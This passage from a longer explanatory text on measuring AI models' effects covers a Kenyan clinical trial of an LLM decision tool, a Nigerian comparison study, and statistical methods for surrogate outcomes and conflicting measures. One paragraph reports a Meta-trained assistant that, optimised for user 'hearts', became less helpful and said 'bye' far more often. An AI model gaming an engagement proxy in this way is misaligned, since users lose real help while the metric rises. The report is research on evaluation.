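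Some of this disagreement arises because people are asking different questions. Someone can believe that an assistant should write the best honest cover letter it can for whoever asks, and also that a government should count displaced applicants before it pays for everyone to have such an assistant. How the loss comes about also matters, since losing to a stronger application is part of fair competition but having to correct a colleague's careless work is not. Even someone who counts only the user's interests has to include the user's relationships, because a user who loses a friend after an assistant talked her out of apologizing is worse off.

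Researchers don't have to settle the question to report their results usefully. They can let G be the gain to users, L the loss to others, and w the weight that a reader gives to other people's losses:

total benefit = G − w × L

A weight of 0 counts only users, and a weight of 1 counts everyone equally. The total is zero when w = G/L. For the AI-written job posts, L was six times G, so the drafts did more harm than good if job seekers' losses count for more than a sixth as much as employers' time savings. For the 100 applicants, the gain and the loss were three jobs each, so the total is positive for any weight below 1, and the two sides would disagree about the application assistant.

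## One medical trial in Kenya, measured several ways

Few studies apply more than two or three measures to the same people, so when two measures disagree, it is often hard to tell whether differences in the measures or in the people explain the disagreement. One exception is a randomized trial at Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic network whose 2025 study relied on physicians' ratings of medical records. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured one AI tool's effects on patients' health, expert ratings, prescriptions, satisfaction and costs.

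The trial began in April 2025, four days after the earlier study ended. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult, almost the same GPT-4o tool as in that study, and 51 to work without it. Both groups used the same record system. Over 12 weeks, 9,691 patients enrolled at 16 clinics, and the main analysis covers 9,347 of them. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in designing or analyzing the study. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

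### Results on each measure

| Measure | With AI | Without AI | Adjusted comparison (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days (9,347 patients) | 2.2% | 2.0% | Odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospitalization or death (same patients) | 0.3% | 0.4% | Odds ratio 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Appropriate diagnosis, rated by experts (2,000 records) | – | – | Odds ratio 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
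| Appropriate treatment plan, rated by experts (same records) | – | – | Odds ratio 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Satisfaction, median out of 5 (826 patients) | 4 | 4 | Odds ratio 1.02 (0.70 to 1.49) |
| Correct use of antibiotics for fever (315 patients) | 42% | 46% | Odds ratio 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Antibiotic spending per patient | $3.71 | $3.85 | $0.15 less ($0.04 to $0.25 less) |

The main outcome was treatment failure. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, died, or had a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and neither they nor the patients knew who had been treated with AI support. There were 102 failures with AI and 94 without. After adjustment, the estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with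 a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

Six Kenyan family physicians rated the records without knowing which clinicians had the AI tool. If 75 percent of treatment plans were appropriate without AI, an odds ratio of 1.71 would mean that about 84 percent were appropriate with it. The ratio does not mean that there were 71 percent more good plans.

Patients were equally satisfied in both groups. They never saw the tool, and the median visit lasted 11 minutes either way, so they had little reason to notice a difference.

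Clinicians with AI prescribed antibiotics to 76 percent of feverish patients, compared with 79 percent for clinicians without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Across all patients, antibiotic spending was $0.15 lower per patient with AI, more than the $0.04 per patient that the model cost to run. Spending could differ even if prescribing rates didn't, because the spending figures cover far more people and clinicians may have chosen cheaper drugs. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents cheaper choices as the reason, but Agweyu and colleagues suggest them only as a possibility. The saving needs confirmation in another trial, because the researchers compared several categories of medication without correcting for the number of comparisons, and PATH, the trial's sponsor, didn't list the saving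 among the planned outcomes in the summary it published beforehand, *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025). The $0.04 also leaves out the cost of building and supporting the tool.

### Why the raw rates and the adjusted ratio point in opposite directions

Based on the raw rates, the odds of treatment failure were 1.08 times as high with AI as without it, but 0.77 times as high after adjustment for clinic and clinician. The result could reverse because the researchers randomized clinicians rather than patients, which left patients very unevenly divided between the two groups at some clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with AI and 24 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, 90 saw a clinician with AI and 585 saw one without. In the 2025 study, Korom and colleagues had split the clinicians evenly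 within each clinic, but Agweyu and colleagues don't describe doing this.

An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result. Suppose the first clinic has sicker patients, so treatment fails more often there:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| First clinic | 84 of 2,800 (3.0%) | 48 of 1,200 (4.0%) |
| Second clinic | 9 of 1,200 (0.75%) | 28 of 2,800 (1.0%) |
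| Both clinics | 93 of 4,000 (2.3%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

AI lowers the failure rate by a quarter at each clinic, but the overall rate is higher with AI because most of the patients treated with AI went to the clinic where failures were common.

Adjusting for the clinic mostly means comparing patients who went to the same one. Adjusting for the clinician can't work the same way, because no clinician worked both with and without the tool, but it keeps a few busy clinicians from dominating the result. In the raw rates, a clinician who saw 300 patients counts ten times as much as one who saw 30. Since adjustment reversed the result, patients in the AI group had probably gone more often to clinics with high failure rates, or seen busier clinicians who had high failure rates.

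The adjusted ratio is the fairer comparison, but it depends heavily on the statistical model. At the average failure rate, the 24 Kawangware patients without AI would have had about half a failure between them, so that clinic allows almost no direct comparison. The estimates favored AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it seems because the model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. Those losses are small for a trial of this size but large compared with the difference between the groups, which was just eight failures.

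Reports of the trial gave different impressions because they used different figures. The University of Birmingham reported the raw rates of 2.2 and 2.0 percent. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Both reports are accurate, but the first suggests slight harm and the second a benefit, neither of which the trial established.

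### Why better records did not clearly reduce failures

The simplest explanation is that there were too few failures to detect a realistic improvement. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2 percent to 1 percent. They write that failures were rarer than expected, but the rate without AI was 2 percent, as they had assumed. They were too optimistic in hoping the tool would halve that rate.

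A rough calculation shows how little the two results conflict. Suppose the tool raises the share of appropriate treatment plans from 75 to 84 percent, about as much as the experts' ratings imply. Suppose also that treatment fails for 5 percent of patients with an inappropriate plan and 1 percent of the others. The overall failure rate would then fall from

0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2.0%

to

0.16 × 5% + 0.84 × 1% = 1.64%

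Detecting this difference would take about 65,000 patients, based on the formula used earlier to compare two assistants' success rates and the trial's allowance for clustering by clinician. So even if the experts are entirely right about the better plans, a trial of 9,691 patients would probably not detect the benefit.

Hospitalizations and deaths are rarer still. Simulations after the first results suggested that detecting a modest change in them would take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* (2023), a study of a different digital tool, recorded 1,075 clinical failures among 28,759 children, more than five times as many failures as at Penda. The larger numbers gave a more precise estimate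 of the ratio between the groups, which was 0.97 with an interval of 0.85 to 1.10.

Many illnesses also get better whatever the clinician does. Sixty percent of the Penda patients had a fever or an infection, and about 98 percent of patients in each group avoided treatment failure. Diagnosing a cold more accurately improves the record but hardly changes the patient's next two weeks. The tool might matter more for conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and malnutrition. The researchers found no sign of this, but only 1,098 patients had such a condition. At the average rate, about 23 of them would have had a treatment failure, which is far too few to show whether the tool helped these patients more.

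Fourteen days may have been too short to see some benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The tool flagged his fast heart rate, and she listened to his heart. A specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. If she had missed the defect, the boy might have seemed well two weeks later, in which case a trial would have recorded no failure.

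For high blood pressure, though, a longer follow-up would probably not have shown a benefit such as fewer strokes. Any such benefit would have to begin with more diagnosis or treatment, and the trial found no increase in either. Clinicians with AI newly diagnosed hypertension in 4.7 percent of adults, compared with 5.5 percent without AI. They started treatment for 17 percent of those patients, compared with 24 percent without AI. Both differences could be due to chance.

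Clinicians often didn't follow the advice fully. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the most serious kind, and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92 percent of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 20 percent of cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The panel considered their response justified only 28 percent of the time.

Clinicians' approval of the tool was a poor guide to whether they used its advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) studied an earlier version of the tool that clinicians had to open themselves. Clinicians rated 31 percent of its answers in 2024, and 99.5 percent of those ratings were thumbs-up. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,469 visits from part of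 the same period. In 62 percent of those visits, clinicians changed nothing in response to the tool. They also adopted, at least in part, 67 of the 115 recommendations that reviewers considered harmful, though later checks found no resulting harm to patients.

Ignored advice may have reduced the tool's effect, but it would have reduced the improvement in the records too, so it can't fully explain why the records improved while failures didn't clearly fall. The same applies to good habits that clinicians in the comparison group may have retained after using the tool in the earlier study.

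### Better notes, or better care, in Nigeria

As in the 2025 study, the tool may have improved clinicians' notes more than their care. Clinicians at Penda could copy its suggestions into their notes, so the experts may partly have been rating the AI's text. Neither antibiotic use for fever nor hypertension care changed, which fits this explanation. The lower antibiotic spending is the main sign that the tool also changed what clinicians prescribed.

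Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested the difference directly at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers with three years of training examined 660 patients. They wrote a care plan for each one, then could revise it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient independently. The physician later judged both versions of the plan without being told which was which, though physicians guessed correctly somewhat more often than chance. (A labeling mistake early in the study meant that only the later patients could count toward these judgments.)

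The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients and said the model had helped them provide better care in 95 percent of visits. But the physicians who had met the patients found errors in 64 percent of the original plans, and the feedback lowered this by only about 1 percentage point, a change that could easily be due to chance.

For 59 of the patients, academic physicians also judged the plans from the written records alone. They found errors in 63 percent of the original plans and thought the feedback had lowered the error rate by 16 percentage points. The clinic physicians, judging plans for the same patients, saw a reduction of 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

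Laboratory tests gave little support to the more favorable view. The feedback led health workers to order 27 more anemia tests, only one of which was positive. When the researchers tested patients more broadly, about 11 percent had anemia, so the model was not identifying the patients likely to have it. The feedback did help workers avoid 30 unnecessary malaria tests, but it did not significantly improve whether patients would have received the right treatment for malaria, anemia or urinary infections.

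The academic physicians may still have been right about some patients. Much of the disagreement concerned people with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and the academics had more training in judging long-term risks. But the clinic physicians may have known that a patient was unlikely to keep up with more aggressive treatment. The 59 patients were not a random sample, because the researchers chose cases in which the clinic physicians had seen serious harm or a large difference between the two plans.

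The Nigerian study makes it more likely that the Penda panel overestimated the improvement in care, but it doesn't show by how much. Having a second physician examine some of Penda's patients would have helped answer that. For now, the shortage of failures is the better-supported explanation, since there were too few to detect a realistic benefit even if every improvement in the records was genuine.

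### Choosing the main outcome

Treatment failure, like the ratings of medical notes, depended on expert judgment. The same six physicians decided which events counted. Two of them independently reviewed each reported event to decide whether it met the definition and was related to the original visit, and a third decided if they disagreed. They didn't know whether the clinician had used AI, which protects against favoritism. But it takes more judgment to decide that a prescription was inappropriate or a diagnosis was missed than to confirm a death. The panel also reviewed only reported events, so it could not count a heart defect that everyone had missed.

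Combining many kinds of failure into one measure gives a trial more events to count, but a return visit for a lingering cough then counts as much as a death. A tool that prevented a few deaths but prompted more patients to return for a check could appear harmful.

Agweyu and colleagues do not settle which main outcome would suit a general-purpose tool in a field as broad as primary care. A measure specific to one disease captures only a small part of what the tool does. Hospitalizations and deaths matter most, but measuring effects on them requires very large trials. After an early safety review, PATH asked two outside academics how much larger the trial would have to be to include serious events as a second main outcome. The researchers decided not to extend the trial because, at their recruitment pace, reaching 100,000 patients would have taken almost two and a half years, and newer models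 would by then have surpassed the version of GPT-4o they were testing.

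## Statistical methods for reconciling measures that disagree

At Penda, expert ratings and treatment failures probably disagreed because there were too few failures to show a realistic benefit. Besides chance, two measures can disagree because they cover different periods, reflect different things, count different people, or differ in how much the assistant can influence them. Researchers should identify the reason before they combine the measures or choose between them.

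### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Start with chance. Suppose an assistant raises task scores by 0.20 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.04 to 0.36) and wellbeing by 0.05 (−0.11 to 0.21). Only the first effect is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two effects differ. Researchers have to test the difference itself, which is 0.15. If the same people supplied both measures, its standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is

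√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two effects and r is the correlation between the measures. Here each standard error is about 0.08. With r = 0.3, the formula gives 0.095, and the interval for the difference runs from −0.04 to 0.34. Chance could explain the whole disagreement.

To test whether timing is the cause, researchers can repeat the early measure when they take the late one. If task scores rose on the first day and wellbeing fell after six months, they would test task performance again at six months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, who mostly agreed that an effect on a given measure seldom changes direction over time. In one exception, Facebook began sending only relevant notifications, and people spent less time on the site at first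 but more than the comparison group after a year. The platforms mostly track engagement and revenue, so their experience provides little evidence about how effects on wellbeing develop.

If timing isn't the cause, the measures may reflect different things. Random error keeps scores on two questionnaires from agreeing perfectly, but researchers can correct for it by dividing the correlation between the scores by the square root of the product of the questionnaires' reliabilities. A correlation of 0.40 between scales with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8 becomes 0.40/√0.56, or about 0.53, while the corrected correlation between two measures of the same thing should be much closer to 1.

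Estimating the assistant's influence on self-ratings requires a comparison with ratings from someone the assistant has not persuaded. Suppose people without the assistant rate their own work 0.5 points higher than their supervisors do, and people with it rate their work 0.8 points higher. The 0.3-point difference is an estimate of the assistant's direct influence on the self-ratings, the term bI in the earlier equation. This works only if the supervisors don't know who had the assistant and judge the same aspects of the work as the workers do.

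Finally, researchers should check whether both measures count the same people. Suppose 40 of every 100 people without an assistant take a new job and rate it 7 out of 10 on average. With the assistant, the same 40 people take jobs they like equally well, and another 10 take jobs they rate 5. Average job satisfaction falls to 6.6, although nobody likes a job less because of the assistant. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, warns against outcomes that exist only for people the treatment helped select, and recommends outcomes that exist for everyone in the trial. Life satisfaction would work here, because people who turned down a job can report it too.

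### Why two self-reports may agree

Agreement between measures can be as misleading as disagreement, since two measures may agree only because they use the same method. To check for this, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table.

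In this invented example, several hundred people who moved for work report how well their jobs are going and how well they sleep. Their partners answer the same questions about them. The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities.

| | Job, own report | Sleep, own report | Job, partner's report | Sleep, partner's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job, own report | (0.85) | | | |
| Sleep, own report | 0.60 | (0.80) | | |
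| Job, partner's report | 0.25 | 0.15 | (0.75) | |
| Sleep, partner's report | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | (0.80) |

Self-reports of job quality and sleep have a correlation of 0.60 when the same person gives both, but only 0.10 or 0.15 when one person reports on the job and the other on sleep. Most of the agreement therefore comes from the same person answering both questions, perhaps in a cheerful or gloomy mood. If an assistant improved both self-reports in a trial, the second improvement would add little to the evidence from the first.

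Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. First, measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially. Second, that correlation should be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method. Third, it should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Fourth, the traits should be related in a similar pattern whatever the method. In the example, the same-trait correlations of 0.25 and 0.30 are modest but meet the second requirement. They fail the third because the correlations between different traits measured by the same method are higher, at 0.60 and 0.45. Checking the fourth requires at least three traits.

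In real data, two measures of the same trait can barely agree. Campbell and Fiske reanalyzed a 1934 study that measured schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive through classmates' ratings and a word-association test. The classmates' ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, while the two methods' measures of the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16.

In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that the original approach uses raw correlations, which mix real relationships with measurement error, and has no formal significance tests. Their version measures each trait with several questions, estimates the correlations without the measurement error, and tests each requirement. They also caution against treating all of a method's influence on scores as error. For example, a person's general contentment may raise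 all her self-reports, and a researcher studying wellbeing would want to measure that contentment.

### When an early measure can replace a later one

According to *Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods for surrogate measures, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989 that a test for an effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. This requires more than a surrogate that predicts the outcome. The surrogate must also capture the whole effect of the treatment:

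E[Y | S, T] = E[Y | S]

Here Y is the outcome after a year, S is the surrogate after a month, T shows whether a person had the assistant, and E is the average. Among people with the same surrogate score after a month, those with and without the assistant must do equally well, on average, after a year. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard", because any effect that bypasses the surrogate violates it.

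Ignoring the requirement can be dangerous. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats. Regulators approved it because patients with more irregular heartbeats were more likely to die of heart problems, but later trials found that it increased cardiac deaths. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse.

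An assistant could make people more confident in their decisions but less satisfied with their lives. Suppose that in past data, each extra point of confidence in a decision goes with 0.5 points more life satisfaction a year later. A new assistant raises confidence by 0.4 points, so researchers predict a gain of 0.2. But the assistant also discourages people from reading their contracts, which lowers their satisfaction by 0.3 points. Even if confidence does raise satisfaction as predicted, the net effect is a loss of 0.1. If confident people in the past data were more satisfied only because they had better options to begin with, raising confidence would have no effect, and the loss would be 0.3.

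Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, reduce this risk by combining several early measures. They use older data to learn how the early measures S and people's initial characteristics X predict the later outcome:

μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

This prediction is the surrogate index. In a randomized trial, the estimated long-term effect is the average index among people with the treatment minus the average among people without it. Suppose older data show that one-year wellbeing rises by 0.3 points for each point of sleep quality after a month and by 0.2 for each point of job satisfaction. If an assistant raises sleep quality by 0.10 points and job satisfaction by 0.25, its predicted effect on wellbeing is

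0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.08

The method rests on three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Nothing unmeasured affects both who gets the treatment and how they do. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy.** The early measures together capture the treatment's whole effect on the later outcome, as Prentice required.
- **Comparability.** The early measures predict the later outcome in the same way in the older data and in the new trial.

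Using several early measures makes surrogacy more plausible. In an example from Athey and colleagues, a misleading ad will seem to increase sales if researchers count only clicks, but also measuring the time people spend on the seller's website can help show that the ad is misleading.

They tested the method on a job-training program in four parts of California. They treated Riverside as the new trial, hid its long-term results, and learned the index from the other three places. Employment data from the first six quarters were enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years, with a standard error 35 percent smaller than that of the direct estimate. The index can be more precise because it leaves out later ups and downs unrelated to the program.

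When a new trial has no long-term results, its data can't show that the assumptions are wrong. Comparability is especially doubtful for AI assistants because the older data may come from people who used a much weaker model or none at all, and a job seeker's confidence may predict less about her future once an assistant can produce that confidence in a few minutes.

### Learning from past experiments

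A company that has run many experiments can check the link between early and late effects more directly. It plots the late effect against the early effect for every past experiment that recorded both, then fits a line through the points. If late effects have typically been 0.6 times as large as early ones, a new early gain of 0.20 suggests a late gain of 0.12.

Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe preferred this method to comparing users, because people who are active early may stay for other reasons, such as having more free time. But if the treatment group in one experiment happens to contain keener users, both its early and late effects will look too large. Across many experiments, these chance differences create a correlation between early and late effects even if no treatment had any effect. Researchers can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment's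 users in two, then measuring the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

Past experiments also provide little evidence about how harm develops, because companies stop obviously bad treatments early. A line fitted to one type of change may not fit another type. The link seen in past data between a surrogate and the outcome it stands for can also fail once developers train a system on the surrogate, an example of Goodhart's law.

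Meta has calibrated an early measure for a conversational assistant in this way. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours. They ran each new version of the assistant on 4,832 fixed examples and scored its answers, so no user had to try it first. They then used past A/B tests to convert the scores, along with three other features, into predicted effects on engagement over seven days.

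The main test covered 113 comparisons from eight experiments that ran after the researchers had fixed the formula:

| | Classifier alone | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of an effect that were right | 24 of 72 | 58 of 75 |
| Significant effects predicted correctly | 24 of 68 | 58 of 68 |
| Predictions in the wrong direction | 31 | 0 |

Almost all of the improvement came from comparisons between models of different capability levels, where the classifier alone usually gave the wrong model the higher score. The calibrated score took capability level into account. In the 78 comparisons between models of the same level, calibration made little difference. The study is good evidence that past experiments can correct a misleading score, but the calibrated score predicts engagement, not benefit.

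Some companies also hope to replace the users in such tests with simulated ones. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out that predicting long-term effects this way takes two surrogate steps. Simulated behavior has to stand in for people's early behavior, and that early behavior for the later outcome. An error in either step can make the prediction wrong.

### Four ways to reach a verdict

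Measures sometimes disagree because an assistant really helps in one respect and harms in another. No statistical correction can remove that conflict, so someone has to decide how to weigh the help against the harm.

Suppose a trial compares two assistants with no assistant and measures the effects in standard deviations:

| | Task success | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | +0.30 | −0.10 |
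| Assistant B | +0.10 | +0.05 |

Researchers could name one primary outcome before the trial, combine the measures into a composite, refuse any assistant that worsens a key measure, or report each result separately. These rules lead to different choices:

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Task success is the primary outcome | A |
| Wellbeing is the primary outcome | B |
| Composite with equal weights | A |
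| Highest task success without lower wellbeing | B |
| Separate reporting | Readers decide |

Naming one primary outcome in advance keeps researchers from choosing whichever measure turns out best. If an assistant has no effect and researchers test five independent measures, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. But if the primary outcome is task success, a verdict based on it alone would ignore any harm to wellbeing.

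**A composite** takes both effects into account. Let w be the weight on tasks and 1 − w the weight on wellbeing. A ranks first when

0.30w − 0.10(1 − w) > 0.10w + 0.05(1 − w)

which simplifies to w > 0.15/0.35, or about 43 percent. As with the weight on other people's losses, reporting this threshold lets readers apply their own priorities. With equal weights, A scores 0.100 and B scores 0.075, a gap that chance could easily produce in all but a very large trial.

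Even the choice of questionnaire can shift the weights. Suppose the wellbeing effects above come from a perfectly reliable scale. On a scale with a reliability of 0.5, random error would spread the scores more widely, and the same effects would shrink to −0.07 and +0.04 standard deviations. Assistant A would then need only about 35 percent of the weight on tasks to rank first, although neither assistant had changed.

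The weights should come from the people affected wherever possible. Before the trial, researchers could ask them to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as a better-paid job with worse sleep and a lower-paid job with better sleep. If everyone agrees on one later outcome, such as wellbeing after five years, a surrogate index can supply the weights instead.

Weights can also reflect how precisely a trial measures each outcome. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, considers companies that care about one main outcome, such as whether subscribers stay, but can rarely detect effects on it. Chou, who works at Netflix, combines the estimated effect on a more sensitive early measure, P, with the estimated effect on the main outcome, Y:

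aP + (1 − a)Y

Past experiments show how closely the true effects on the two measures match, which helps determine the best value of a. With the numbers Chou uses in a simulation, a is about 0.93 for 1,000 people per group and 0.21 for 10,000. The exact values depend on the units, but the main outcome gets all the weight in a large enough trial. This weighting only addresses precision, so if people care about both wellbeing and task success for their own sake, a larger trial is no reason to stop counting either.

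**A rule that no key measure may worsen** prevents a large gain on one measure from offsetting harm on another. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows why developers might want such a rule. Han and colleagues trained an assistant at Meta on a weighted sum of helpfulness, safety and the predicted chance that a user would react with a heart. In earlier data, users who gave more hearts had been more likely to stay. The highest weight on hearts raised hearts by 28 percent but lowered the helpfulness score by 16 percent. The assistant also said "bye" about four times as often, because users tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation. Han and colleagues suggest that future training should optimize for hearts only while helpfulness stays high.

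Such a rule has to specify how much harm is too much and how sure researchers must be. If it rejects an assistant only for statistically significant harm, a harmful assistant can easily pass in a small trial. A better rule requires the confidence interval to exclude any loss beyond a stated limit. If the interval for B's effect on wellbeing runs from −0.07 to 0.17, B passes with a limit of 0.10 but not 0.05. The rule should also protect only a few measures, because a harmless assistant with a 90 percent chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 35 percent chance of passing them all.

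**Separate reporting** shows every result and suits readers with different priorities, but a developer still needs a way to decide which version to release. A sensible combination is to choose one primary outcome and two or three protected measures in advance, then publish every result and the range of weights under which each assistant would rank first.

### Spending a limited budget

Researchers don't have to choose between a cheap measure for many people and a costly one for a few. They can give a questionnaire to everyone and a long expert interview to a random subsample, then use the interviews to correct the questionnaire. The combined estimate is

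C + λ × (Q_all − Q_sub)

C is the gap between people with and without the assistant on the costly measure. Q_all is the same gap on the questionnaire among everyone, and Q_sub is the questionnaire gap in the subsample. The number λ controls how much the questionnaire counts.

Suppose 10,000 people fill in the questionnaire and a random 1,000 of them also have an interview. The assistant's measured benefit is 0.30 on the questionnaire among everyone, 0.34 on the questionnaire in the subsample, and 0.16 in the interviews. The subsample's questionnaire result is slightly higher than everyone's, so the assistant probably looks a little too good in the interviews as well. With λ = 0.7, the corrected estimate is

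0.16 + 0.7 × (0.30 − 0.34) ≈ 0.13

Any influence the assistant has on the questionnaire raises 0.30 and 0.34 equally, apart from chance, so it cancels out, but an influence on the interviews would remain.

How much precision the questionnaire adds depends on r, its correlation with the interview within each group. With the best choice of λ, m interviews drawn from n people are as informative as

m / [1 − r² × (1 − m/n)]

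interviews alone. With r = 0.7, the 1,000 interviews are worth about 1,790. With r = 0.3, they are worth only about 1,090. If a questionnaire costs $2 and an interview $100, the whole design costs $120,000, which would also pay for 1,200 interviews and no questionnaires. The questionnaire is therefore worth adding only if r is above about 0.43.

When a questionnaire costs c and an interview costs k, the best share of people to interview is

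√[(c/k) × (1 − r²)/r²]

or about 14 percent in this example with r = 0.7.

The subsample has to be random. It can't just be the first people who joined the trial, because early volunteers may differ from later ones. Refusals can cause the same problem. The method also needs enough events. In one of Chen's tests, with 30,000 people and a rare outcome, the 95 percent intervals contained the true effect only 85 percent of the time.

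Chen also compared this method with the surrogate index, using data from an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. The index was off by about 25 percent, and its 95 percent intervals contained the right answer only 7 percent of the time. A test for disagreement between the two methods detected it in only 11 percent of the runs. Chen therefore recommends planning the main analysis around the corrected subsample and using the surrogate index only as an additional check.
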